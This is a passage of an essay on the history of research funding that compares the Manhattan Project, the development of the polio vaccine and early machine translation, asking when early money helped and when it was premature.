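| December 1942 | $400–500 million | A pile worked, but no process had made useful amounts of material |
| By the end of the war | About $2.2 billion | Two bomb designs worked |

Until the end of 1941, funders mostly waited for a result before committing more money, but in 1942 they stopped waiting. Groves later wrote that the project always assumed success before it had any real basis to, because it could not otherwise save enough time.

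The haste led to faults in the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. When its first section started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves had to shut it down. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have exposed many of these faults, but building one would also have taken time.

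### The crisis of 1944

Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had to turn the material into a weapon. Its preferred design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. Most of the early work went into a gun for plutonium, the less familiar material, because that design would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group led by Seth Neddermeyer worked on a backup called implosion.

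The gun's one weakness was that a stray neutron could start the chain reaction while the two pieces were still approaching each other, and they would then melt or blow apart before most of the material could react. Some nuclei split spontaneously, without being hit, and release such neutrons, so the pieces must meet before one is likely to start the reaction. Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a pile for a long time would absorb extra neutrons and turn partly into plutonium-240, an isotope that splits spontaneously much more often.

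Until 1944 the laboratory had only tiny samples of plutonium, made in a particle accelerator. In April it received the first samples made in a reactor, and their rate of spontaneous fission was five times higher. Further measurements confirmed this, and on 17 July the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun because no gun could fire fast enough. The project was then spending $100 million a month, partly on a huge plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and had no working design for a bomb that could use Hanford's plutonium. It had a promising design for a uranium bomb but not enough uranium-235.

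The samples came from an intermediate pile at Oak Ridge, which DuPont had insisted on building before the much larger ones at Hanford. The programme was famous for skipping steps, but building this pile first saved several months. Without it, the laboratory might not have discovered the problem until Hanford delivered its first plutonium in February 1945.

Implosion was the only way left to use the plutonium. Explosives would surround a ball of plutonium too small to explode by itself and squeeze it inwards. The nuclei would be closer together, so neutrons would be more likely to hit them, and the ball would exceed the critical mass. Implosion does this much faster than a gun can bring two pieces together. The mathematician John von Neumann had pointed out in late 1943 that a faster, stronger implosion would also work with less plutonium, and with plutonium of lower purity.

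The metal ball was difficult to squeeze evenly because, under enough pressure, metal bulges out much as a water balloon does between someone's fingers. This was a problem in fluid physics, which the laboratory's scientists knew less about than nuclear physics. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, find that the researchers lacked theory, adequate instruments and an established organisation for the experiments they had to run.

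Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks. Separate groups worked at the same time on the flow of the metal, explosives shaped to focus the blast, the source of the first neutrons and the electronics that would fire all the detonators together. They tried several overlapping methods for each question. Because the measurements might prove misleading, Oppenheimer proposed in a letter to Groves that the laboratory close the plutonium gun work in a way it could reverse. For a month, it would be able to restart the work with a delay of no more than a month.

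The laboratory fixed the design around the end of February 1945. On 16 July it tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert, and the explosion was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. In a year of intense work, the laboratory had developed a process that hardly existed when the crisis began. The later spending built on a small early outlay on the less promising design. Neddermeyer's group had been at work since 1943, when implosion looked like a distraction, and von Neumann's ideas were already several months old when the crisis began.

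Hanford's first large pile started well in September 1944, but it lost power after three hours and eventually stopped. The next day it restarted and then faded again. Scientists worked out that fission was producing a form of xenon gas that absorbed neutrons faster than the pile could supply them. Nobody had planned for this, but DuPont's engineers had included many more uranium tubes than the design required, over the objections of scientists who found this too cautious. Filling the extra tubes gave the pile enough power to overcome the xenon.

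### Rivals become stages

The uranium plants were also in trouble in the spring of 1944. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down, and the diffusion plant still had no satisfactory barrier. By July even the British, who had once recommended diffusion over every other method, had given up on it. A funder who had backed only the experts' first choice of 1941 would have had very little to show by then.

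Groves's solution was to use the processes in sequence instead of treating them as competitors. Each one raised the share of uranium-235 in the uranium it took in, so one plant could feed another. An electromagnetic tank can handle only a limited number of atoms a day, so if the share of uranium-235 in its feed rises from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent, it collects about twice as much uranium-235. A process too weak to make bomb material by itself could therefore still be useful as a first stage.

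This made thermal diffusion worth reconsidering. The project's leaders had considered it in 1940 and 1942 but left it out both times. The physicist Philip Abelson had continued the work for the Navy, which Roosevelt had told the project to exclude. In spring 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's slightly enriched product as feed. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. By April 1945 it was clear that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

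Lenfle uses this history to correct the theory of parallel approaches. Economists had mostly described a funder who starts several routes and later chooses the best. Groves and Oppenheimer did drop the centrifuge, but they also moved people from the gun design to implosion, added a route they had earlier rejected, and combined three routes. Three processes at Oak Ridge that each fell short together supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, although in simple models they would be three failures.

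Lenfle writes that the managers switched from having the routes compete to combining them during the crisis of summer 1944. Gosling dates the start of this change to late summer 1943, when the project reduced the diffusion plant's role to supplying partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant. On Gosling's dates, the managers were already combining routes a year before the crisis, which led them to do more of it. This makes the change more gradual but does not affect Lenfle's main point.

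Combining the processes depended on conditions that many research fields lack. The processes all made the same substance, so engineers could connect them without redesigning everything. Groves had authority over all the plants and could see how each was doing. The rejected process also needed another funder, and the Navy supported it for a different purpose. If the Navy had relied on the judgement of Groves's project, Abelson would probably have had no plant for Groves to copy.

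### Germany's choice

German physicists had access to the same published discoveries, and the German army took over uranium research in September 1939, before Roosevelt's committee first met. *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts that two days before Pearl Harbor, the army official Erich Schumann wrote to the research institutes that the work was justified only if it was certain to have an application in the foreseeable future. On 16 December, the same day that officials in Washington approved Bush's expansion, the army decided to cut its funding sharply and hand the project back to a civilian research council.

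The two governments diverged further in June 1942. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but that Germany could not realistically build one in time, according to the biography *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*. Heisenberg asked for modest funds and got them. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) describes Speer's offer to support a small reactor as a possible source of electricity. Roosevelt approved work on four processes the same month.

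Both sides thought that a bomb was possible and would be very expensive, but the Americans were willing to pay for a chance of success, while the Germans wanted certainty. The German physicists' forecast was reasonable, not excessively cautious. The United States was far richer, spent $2.2 billion and worked beyond the reach of enemy bombers, but it did not test a bomb until two months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

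The comparison also can't show what money alone would have done, because Germany's economy was under strain and many of the physicists who drove the American and British work had fled the German government or its allies.

### Did the project succeed because the science was ready?

Casadevall and Fang give the usual explanation for the project's success, which is that the basic science already existed. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the project needed very little new nuclear physics, and that a crash programme in a field whose principles are unknown would be a much riskier investment. They were responding to calls for a crash programme to build artificial intelligence, years before similar proposals for alignment.

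British and American reviewers could reach similar conclusions separately because both could calculate from the same physics. Conant could list the possible processes and say something useful about each. Most importantly, the routes were unlikely to all fail for the same reason. By December 1942 physicists put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at 95 per cent or more, so paying for several ways to make it was a sensible hedge. They understood the uranium gun well enough for the Army to use it at Hiroshima without a full test.

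The explanation fits plutonium less well. When Roosevelt approved the plants, Bush still thought it possible that plutonium would not explode. Smyth, quoted by Lenfle, described many of the project's 1943 research topics on plutonium as "whole fields of investigation" that scientists might profitably study for years. The rate of spontaneous fission, which was also a matter of nuclear physics, ruled out the main design. Martin and Halina are right that the basic principles held, but researchers had to learn a great deal to apply them.

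Their account also begins in 1942, when the Army took over. By then, three years of small grants had helped turn a principle into a list of practical routes to a bomb. If funders had paid for nothing until experts thought a bomb would work, the experts would have had much less reason to think so.

The dates also make the bomb hard to class as a case of early or late money. Nearly all the money came after the US government's own reviewers expected a bomb to work. Before then, the government had approved at most about $300,000, or roughly one dollar in every 7,000 that it finally spent. But several hundred million dollars came early in another sense, because Roosevelt approved full-scale factories in December 1942, before the processes they would use had made useful amounts of anything.

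## The polio vaccine, 1934–1955

Polio is a viral infection that usually causes a mild illness or none, but sometimes destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. This can paralyse people or kill them by stopping their breathing. Most of its victims were children. In 1916, twenty American states recorded 27,363 cases and 7,179 deaths, according to Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Polio Vaccine*. Karl Landsteiner had passed the disease to monkeys in Vienna in 1908 and shown that a virus caused it. By 1911 Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute in New York, was telling reporters that a cure was not far off, but the first effective vaccine did not come until 1955.

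Mass fundraising began in January 1934, when dances across the country for President Roosevelt's birthday raised over $1 million. Roosevelt had caught polio as an adult. Emrich and Richter (2021), in the second part of *Polio*, report that 70 per cent of the money went to local treatment and relief, and 30 per cent to Roosevelt's treatment centre at Warm Springs, Georgia. From 1935, a Birthday Ball Commission spent the 30 per cent share on research instead, mostly on attempts to make a vaccine.

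### The vaccines of 1935

A vaccine makes the body produce antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. Two researchers in the United States had polio vaccines ready by 1935, both made from the ground-up spinal cords of infected monkeys. Maurice Brodie, who worked under William Park at New York City's health department, killed the virus with formaldehyde. John Kolmer of Temple University in Philadelphia used live virus that he believed he had weakened.

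Brodie had to treat the virus with formaldehyde long enough to leave none of it live, but not so long that the vaccine became less effective. *Active Immunization Against Poliomyelitis* (Brodie and Park, 1935) describes treating the virus for 8 to 12 hours, so that it was only just inactive. One dose produced antibodies in 22 of 26 children, and two doses did so in all ten who received them. After more than 2,300 vaccinations, Brodie and Park called the vaccine perfectly safe, though they accepted that only a comparison during epidemics would show whether it prevented polio.

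Kolmer thought his strain had probably lost its power to infect people because it had passed through so many monkeys. He also treated it with sodium ricinoleate, a soap made from castor oil. Kolmer, Klugh and Rule (1935), in *A Successful Method for Vaccination Against Acute Anterior Poliomyelitis*, tested the vaccine on 25 children, starting with Kolmer's two sons. Of the 15 children who had no antibodies beforehand, 11 produced them. Kolmer and his colleagues declared the vaccine ready for use on this evidence. Kolmer later admitted in a letter that he no longer believed the soap weakened the virus.

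According to Invention & Technology, about 9,000 people received Brodie's vaccine and 12,000 received Kolmer's, while Emrich and Richter (2020), in the first part of *Polio*, give more than 4,500 and 10,725 children. James Leake of the US Public Health Service reported 12 cases of polio after vaccination, six of them fatal. At a meeting in St Louis in November 1935, he begged Kolmer to stop. Thomas Rivers, a virologist at the Rockefeller Institute, remembered Leake calling Kolmer a murderer. Benison (1967) notes in *Tom Rivers*, an edited set of interviews, that the printed record is milder but that Leake confirmed using very harsh language. Doctors stopped using both vaccines. Brodie lost his university post, while Kolmer taught until 1957.

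Neither inventor had a proper control group, so nobody could tell how much polio the vaccines had prevented or caused. Gilliam and Onstott tested Brodie's vaccine in four places in North Carolina and Virginia (*Results of Field Studies with the Brodie Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, 1936). Parents applied on behalf of 1,452 children. The researchers chose about half of the children to be vaccinated, and 458 turned up. None of the 1,452 children caught polio, so the study could not show whether the vaccine worked.

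Vaccines were hard to test because polio was rare, even in a bad season. About 74 in every 100,000 local children had caught it. Gilliam and Onstott calculated that, at that rate, a fair test of a vaccine that prevented 80 per cent of cases would need 27,000 children, half of them unvaccinated. About ten of the unvaccinated children and two of the vaccinated would fall ill. At the same rate, about eight of Kolmer's 10,725 children would have caught polio without a vaccine, and he reported nine cases. The totals therefore could not show whether his vaccine was dangerous, and Leake had to argue from the clinical details of individual cases.

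### What nobody knew yet

Harry Weaver, who later directed research for the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, told its trustees that three mistaken beliefs had set the direction of research in this period (Weaver 1953, *Progress in Research on Poliomyelitis*). Scientists thought that there was one type of poliovirus, that it grew only in nerve cells, and that it entered the body through the nose.

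Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one does not protect against the others. A vaccine made from a single strain would have left children vulnerable to the other two, even if Brodie or Kolmer had prepared it perfectly. Frank Burnet and Jean Macnamara had found two types in Australia in 1931, but their discovery had little effect in the United States. Rivers blamed this on Flexner and a colleague, who acted as if there were only one type and whose authority younger researchers hesitated to question.

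The belief about nerve cells made vaccine makers rely on monkey spinal cords. Injected nerve tissue can cause the body to attack its own brain, and there were never enough cords. By Kolmer's figures, one monkey's cord made vaccine for 40 to 75 children. Brodie's vaccine contained two and a half times as much cord and required larger doses, so on the same figures one monkey would have supplied about six children.

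The mistaken belief that polio enters the body through the nose came largely from Flexner's use of rhesus monkeys, which, unlike people, do not catch polio by mouth. Other researchers later sprayed chemicals into children's noses to keep the virus out. The sprays did not prove useful, and some people lost their sense of smell.

Rivers summed up the Birthday Ball Commission's research as a "minus", but he was hardly neutral, having joined its advisory board to cut off Park's grants. Emrich and Richter are more favorable to Brodie and say his vaccine gave children immunity comparable to that of adults. But the vaccine used up one monkey for every six children, so it could never have protected a whole country.

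### A vaccine at the bottom of the list

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis replaced the commission in 1938. Its president, Roosevelt's former law partner Basil O'Connor, asked Rivers for a list of research priorities. Rivers began with basic questions about how the virus affects human tissue, how it enters the body, where it settles, how it reaches the nervous system, and how it leaves the body and spreads. He listed producing a good vaccine last, as Invention & Technology reports.

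Paul de Kruif, who had been the commission's secretary, thought an organised attack on polio made sense because scientists could study the disease in monkeys under controlled conditions. In *What Science Is Doing*, de Kruif (1938) blamed the slow progress on the cost of the animals. He was right about the cost, but researchers had also drawn the wrong conclusions from monkeys about how people catch polio.

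The Foundation asked the public to post dimes to the White House, and its "March of Dimes" raised nearly $19 million in 1945. The Foundation paid for patient care as well as research. In May 1939 it announced its largest single grant up to then, $161,350, for a polio centre at the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama that would treat Black patients whom Warm Springs turned away. By comparison, its later programme to count the types of poliovirus cost about $450,000 a year.

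According to Weaver, the Foundation's researchers had not found a single method of controlling polio worth testing in the first ten years, up to the end of 1947. They had often made the mistake of using too few monkeys in experiments, and had put much effort into studying easier viruses in the hope of learning about polio indirectly. But they had learned that the virus enters through the digestive tract and that most infections cause no paralysis. They had also found that people in places with poor sanitation usually acquired antibodies early in life and were seldom paralysed.

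The Foundation had also trained people, some of whom later searched for viruses that cause cancer. In 1938 only a handful of scientists were qualified to do this work, so there would have been very few competent people to spend a much larger research budget.

From 1948 Weaver brought small groups of researchers together to agree on objectives and design experiments. They decided to run fewer experiments with more animals in each, at a much higher cost. The Foundation set up a centre that could house 3,000 monkeys and deliver more than 20,000 a year, so that laboratories could compare results from similar animals.

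Even then, medical schools were reluctant to accept large grants because they had to pay for the extra space, staff and utilities themselves. *The Cost of Slashing Indirect Costs of Research* credits Weaver with introducing payments for these overheads in 1950. Through these payments, the Foundation in effect funded the capacity universities needed to use its grants.

### Counting the types

Scientists in the Foundation's typing programme compared more than 100 strains of poliovirus in monkeys to find out how many types existed. Two strains belong to the same type if immunity to one protects against the other. The scientists repeated the same procedures seven days a week for three years, at a cost of more than $1,370,000. In 1951 the work confirmed that there were three types, according to the Science History Institute.

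Vaccine makers now knew which types of poliovirus a vaccine had to cover. Burnet and Macnamara had already shown that strains could differ, so this result took money, monkeys and patience rather than a new idea. Of all the steps towards the vaccine, it was the one a donor could most nearly have achieved through funding alone.

### Leftover flasks

A vaccine also required a large supply of virus, which typing could not provide. A virus multiplies only inside living cells, so the alternative to infecting monkeys was tissue culture, keeping cells alive in a flask or test tube. In 1936 Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky grew poliovirus this way in human nerve tissue, but it failed to grow in other tissue. This seemed to confirm that poliovirus needed nerve cells. Sabin later found that the result applied only to their strain, which had been passed from one monkey brain to the next for 20 years.

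John Enders set up a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital in 1947, but he was not trying to overturn this result. He had taken up mumps during the war because better-known researchers were already working on the main military diseases. The Foundation helped pay for his laboratory with a five-year grant for basic research on viruses in general, and at first nobody there worked on polio.

His colleague Thomas Weller was trying to grow chickenpox virus in skin and muscle from human embryos. Weller used penicillin and streptomycin to kill stray bacteria, and found that regularly changing the fluid around the tissue kept it alive longer, which gave the virus more time to grow. At Enders's suggestion, he added poliovirus from the laboratory freezer to some leftover flasks, and it grew. A third member of the team, Frederick Robbins, tried the same strain in mouse intestine without success. The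 three then worked only on polio and published their discovery in 1949.

Manufacturers could now grow as much virus as they needed without using dangerous nerve tissue. Researchers could measure virus and antibodies in test tubes instead of monkeys, in less than a quarter of the time. Weaver called tissue culture the "keystone" of polio research and said that without it he would have doubted that anyone could control the disease in the foreseeable future. The Foundation had paid for the discovery without asking for it. If it had restricted Enders to polio, it would have ruled out the chickenpox experiments that made the discovery possible.

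Researchers still did not know whether antibodies in the blood prevented paralysis or were only a by-product of infection. A Foundation grantee tested this by injecting people with gamma globulin, a concentrate of antibodies from donated blood, much of it supplied by the American Red Cross. The injections gave some protection for about six weeks. That was too short to be practical, but it showed that fairly small amounts of antibody could prevent paralysis, so a vaccine that produced antibodies against all three types of poliovirus should work.

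In January 1953 Weaver told the trustees that they probably did not need to wait for any new principle or technique. Researchers now had a method for developing a polio vaccine, though Weaver still refused to say when one would be ready.

### Salk and the trial of 1954

Jonas Salk had helped develop a killed-virus influenza vaccine with money from the US Army. After he moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1947, the Foundation recruited him for the typing programme, which he later said most people regarded as "routine drudgery". The work taught him about all three types of poliovirus just as Enders's group learned to grow them. He used Foundation money to grow the viruses in monkey kidney cells and kill them with formaldehyde.

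Salk's vaccine was the same in principle as Brodie's, but it covered all three types of poliovirus. Salk also had a measurement that Brodie lacked, the rate at which formaldehyde reduced the virus's infectivity. If each day in formaldehyde left a tenth of the live virus, for example, Salk could calculate how many days would make a batch safe.

Salk moved about as fast as Brodie had. He began testing on people in 1952, and a pilot study of 15,000 children followed in 1953 (Emrich and Richter, 2021, third part of *Polio*). Many virologists, including Sabin, doubted that a killed virus could protect people well enough, but O'Connor pressed for a national trial in 1954.

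That trial cost more than $17 million, over twelve times as much as the typing programme. Salk's former mentor Thomas Francis designed and led it. About 650,000 children received injections, 440,000 of them with vaccine and the rest with a placebo. Researchers observed another 1,080,000 who had no injection. In some areas they compared vaccinated children with those given the placebo, and in others with those they only observed. The second comparison is weaker because families who volunteer may differ from those who do not, as Gilliam and Onstott had warned in 1936. The placebo comparison avoided this problem. Researchers injected more than twenty times as many children as Gilliam and Onstott had thought necessary.

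On 12 April 1955 Francis announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. It had prevented 80 to 90 per cent of cases.

### The Cutter incident

The US government licensed six companies to make the vaccine within hours of the announcement. Two weeks later, some vaccinated children developed polio. Investigators found that Cutter Laboratories in California had released 120,000 doses containing live virus. Cell debris had shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde, so it died more slowly than Salk's calculations required. Neither the company's tests nor the government's oversight had caught the error. The surgeon general suspended all polio vaccination on 8 May.

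The virus also spread from vaccinated children to other people. Emrich and Richter count 56 cases of paralysis among those vaccinated and 113 among people who caught polio from them, with five deaths in each group. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports 164 cases of severe paralysis, and *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* reports 200 paralysed children. Both report ten deaths.

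The vaccine's overall speed probably saved far more people than the incident harmed. According to the Lasker Foundation's *O'Connor, Basil*, reported US cases fell from an average of 38,700 a year in 1950–54 to 5,500 in 1957. Delaying that decline by a year would have meant roughly 33,000 more cases, though many would not have involved paralysis. But the government licensed the vaccine in an afternoon, and a few weeks of closer checks on each manufacturer might have prevented the accident with much less than a year's delay. After investigators found the cause and the government tightened its rules, manufacturers produced 400 million safe doses by 1962.

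### Would more money in 1938 have brought the vaccine sooner?

The answer depends on which of the missing pieces money could have supplied.

| What the vaccine needed | When it came | Who paid | What stood in the way in 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of virus types | 1951 | The Foundation | Few trained virologists, too few comparable monkeys, and belief in a single type |
| Virus grown outside nerve tissue | 1949 | Partly the Foundation, through a general grant | No suitable antibiotics, and the misleading result of 1936 |
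| Evidence that antibodies in the blood prevent paralysis | By 1952 | The Foundation, with Red Cross blood products | No large supply of concentrated antibodies |
| Experience with a killed-virus influenza vaccine | 1940s | The US Army | Nobody had made one that worked on a large scale |

Typing the virus strains is the best candidate for work that could have been finished sooner. With enough monkeys and a few more years of training, researchers might have finished it early in the 1940s, but they would still have had no safe way to produce the virus in bulk. Even the monkey centre's 20,000 animals a year could have supplied Brodie's kind of vaccine to only about 120,000 children.

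Tissue culture would have been harder to speed up. Enders and Weller had begun growing viruses in tissue before the war, and they might have succeeded some years earlier if Weller had not left for the army. But more money for polio would not have prevented the war, and streptomycin was not discovered until 1943.

Accounts differ on what delayed the polio vaccine and what sped it up. Rivers thought that chance and deference to Flexner had delayed it, and that it might have come sooner if Flexner had used cynomolgus monkeys, which can catch polio by mouth. Benison replies that Flexner did try again to infect monkeys by feeding after other researchers reported success with cynomolgus monkeys, but that his own experiments still failed. *Nanomedicine and Phage Capsids* cites a book that credits O'Connor for how early the vaccine came. According to *Invention & Technology*, the work that followed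 Rivers's list brought no immediate discoveries but sped up progress after the war. Emrich and Richter credit Enders with the breakthrough.

O'Connor's admirers have a stronger case for the years after 1949 than for those before. Tissue culture came partly from luck, and a donor in 1938 could not have known that a chickenpox experiment would produce it. But when it arrived, the Foundation already had trained virologists, a typing programme well under way and Salk's laboratory in Pittsburgh. Salk was testing a vaccine on children within three years. If the Foundation had spent nothing until the discovery, it would have had to start training virologists in 1949.

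## Machine translation, 1954–1966

The polio foundation had funded research for eleven years when tissue culture provided a way to grow the virus. US government agencies funded machine translation, the use of computers to translate between languages, for about as long, but largely stopped some twenty years before anyone found a method.

### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer. It printed English translations almost at once, including one that newspapers quoted, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, predicted that computers might translate important subjects in several languages within "five, perhaps three" years. The demonstration used six rules, and Dostert estimated that translating scientific literature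 in general might need as many as a hundred (Chemical & Engineering News, 1954).

The program's dictionary held 250 Russian stems and endings, each with at most two English translations and some code numbers (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the ending that followed, and *-a* selected "angle" while *-ya* selected "coal". Other rules swapped two neighbouring words or left one out, and no rule used anything beyond the items next to a word.

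The researchers had also chosen the sentences. Most of the sixty or so were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". None was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses. About twenty covered other subjects, and the researchers had written dictionary codes to fit those particular sentences. A larger dictionary would therefore not have enabled the program to translate ordinary text. But the English was smooth, and many observers assumed the program needed only more words and rules.

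Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract money. In June 1956 Georgetown received $100,000, most of it from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Within months its researchers had abandoned the 1954 approach, and by January 1957 four competing groups there were trying different methods.

### The box in the pen

The field grew quickly. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation, and total spending was about $10,000. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimates that by 1958 spending had reached $3 million a year and the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers. The United States accounted for about half the money.

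By 1960, Bar-Hillel believed that the main goal, fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human's, was unattainable. His argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses a short story about a boy called John, who finds his lost toy box. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Here "pen" means an enclosure for small children, so a program that always translates it as the writing tool gets the sentence wrong. Checking the nearby words doesn't solve the problem. A rule that chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appears would be right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen".

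People understand the story at once because they know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and fits easily in a playpen. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained such facts about objects. When colleagues suggested giving them to the computer, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even a very long list would fall short, because people infer facts they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end.

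He therefore thought the obstacle was one of principle, and that a larger dictionary would not remove it. Sentences like this might be rare in scientific papers, but as long as some occurred, a human would have to check the output. He also warned that early progress could make the problem look mostly solved when the hardest choices remained. For example, rules might cut the possible versions of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but choosing among those eighty would be the hardest part.

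If he was right, Georgetown's four competing methods all lacked the same necessary idea, and a fifth of the same kind would not have helped. He advised sponsors to fund partnerships between computers and human editors instead. But he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn, so his argument applied mainly to programs that relied on people to write down everything the programs needed.

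### What the money bought

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the agencies funding machine translation research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts government spending over about ten years at $19.8 million: $11.9 million from the armed forces, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is closer. The higher total includes linguistic research with little connection to translation, and much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment.

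The Air Force had a working system in Ohio that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, and human editors then corrected the translations. The research also showed linguists that standard grammars, when applied by computer, gave ordinary sentences many more possible structures than they had expected. ALPAC considered the effect on linguistics by far the most important result.

The table shows how the committee compared the Air Force's system with human translators. The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that employed freelance translators with specialist knowledge.

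| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, unedited | $7.63 | – | Unsatisfactory |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | 15 days for 50 pages | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words | Fair to good |
| Computer, with human editing | $36 | 109 days on average | Fair |
| Air Force's own translators | $40 | – | Good |

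The edited machine translations were slow mainly because documents waited for editing and production. Unedited output was cheap, but readers needed about twice as long to read it. The committee valued that extra time at 80 cents per reader for every 1,000 words. At that rate, the saving disappeared once a document had 18 readers, and one agency routinely sent out 175 copies.

The committee's best evidence on translation quality came from an experiment by one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll. He took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and mixed up their sentences. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated how easy each sentence was to understand, from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the machine translations 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable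 study. Eighteen people who knew Russian ranked the translations similarly.

Other parts of the evidence were weaker. Science editors ranked five translations from the Joint Publications Research Service against five from the Air Force, and on average preferred the Research Service's. But one Air Force translation was an unedited human draft, which came last. Excluding it reduces the average gap from 170 points to 115 on the committee's scale of 70 to 700. The difference was not statistically significant even with the draft included.

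In another test, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute both when they translated and when they corrected a computer's version. The four fastest would have lost about a third of their output by switching to correcting, while the four slowest would have gained more than a third. Hutchins objects that the report's main text stressed the negative side of this mixed result. It quoted at length a translator who had found correcting no quicker than translating.

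He also thinks the committee was unfair to compare four current systems with the 1954 demonstration, whose sentences it found more readable. Two of the four were still experimental, and the 1954 program had to handle only sentences its designers had picked. He agrees, though, that the current systems' translations were poor and did not seem to justify the spending. The comparison is also good evidence of how misleading the demonstration had been.

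ALPAC's conclusion depended partly on the lack of urgency. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee saw "no emergency" in translation and said it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need. That judgment was reasonable for American officials who wanted to read Russian, but, as Hutchins points out, the committee ignored businesses and other languages.

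### The advice and the backlash

The committee recommended practical tools for human translators, such as the word lists that a West German military agency produced by computer for each document. In a small trial there, translators without a list took 66 per cent longer on average.

The report also recommended basic research in computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. It said funders should support this work as science and not judge it by its likely contribution to translation. Linguists would use computers to write out detailed grammars and theories of meaning and check them against real text. A statement by Pierce accompanied the report because some people feared that the report alone might end support for computational linguistics too. In it, he suggested $2.5–3 million a year for four or five centres, more than the $2 million a year that the agencies had been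 spending on machine translation and related work. He wanted large projects because small experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

By 1967 only a few American institutions still had translation projects (Science, 1967). Substantial US funding did not return for about twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that it became almost shameful to be interested in the subject. The ALPAC report did not cause all of this decline. Georgetown's funding had ended in 1963 and Harvard's project in 1964, while the University of Texas continued until 1975. But the report persuaded other scientists and the public that machine translation had failed for good.

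Backlash of this kind is a harm of premature funding that the $19.8 million does not include. Someone with a better idea in 1975 would have struggled to get it considered. It is harder to say how much progress was lost, because without the backlash funders might have spent the next twenty years paying for more handwritten rules. Research continued in Europe and Japan during that time, but the statistical method came from an American company.

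### A method from speech recognition

In 1949, five years before the Georgetown demonstration, the mathematician Warren Weaver (not the Harry Weaver of the polio programme) circulated a memorandum that helped start machine translation research. He saw what MT News International (1999) calls the "grave limitations" of translating word for word, and suggested using statistics and the new mathematics of communication. Researchers soon dropped the suggestion, mostly for theoretical reasons, but in 1960 Bar-Hillel thought they were still wasting valuable time collecting statistics.

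In the late 1980s Brown, Mercer and their colleagues at IBM took up statistics again, applying methods from speech recognition to translation (*Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer, 2013). Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that he had earlier worked on information theory.

They started with the records of Canada's parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence F, their program searched for the English sentence E with the highest value of

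P(E) × P(F | E)

P(E) is the probability that someone would write E in English. The program estimated it by counting short sequences of words in English text. P(F | E) is the probability that F would be the French version of E, and the program estimated it from which words tended to occur together in matching sentences. If the same program had worked from Russian, it would have learned from examples to tell coal from angles, and nobody would have had to write a rule for it.

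By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and far more machine-readable text existed. The IBM researchers believed that slow computers and a shortage of text, not the theoretical objections, had been the obstacles to Weaver's idea.

Counting words produced useful translations without giving computers the knowledge of boxes and playpens that Bar-Hillel's sentence required. From about 2014, researchers replaced the counts with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large number of internal values. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of network that they first tested mainly on translation. It became the basis of today's large language models, which have learned enough about the world, mostly from ordinary text, to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly.

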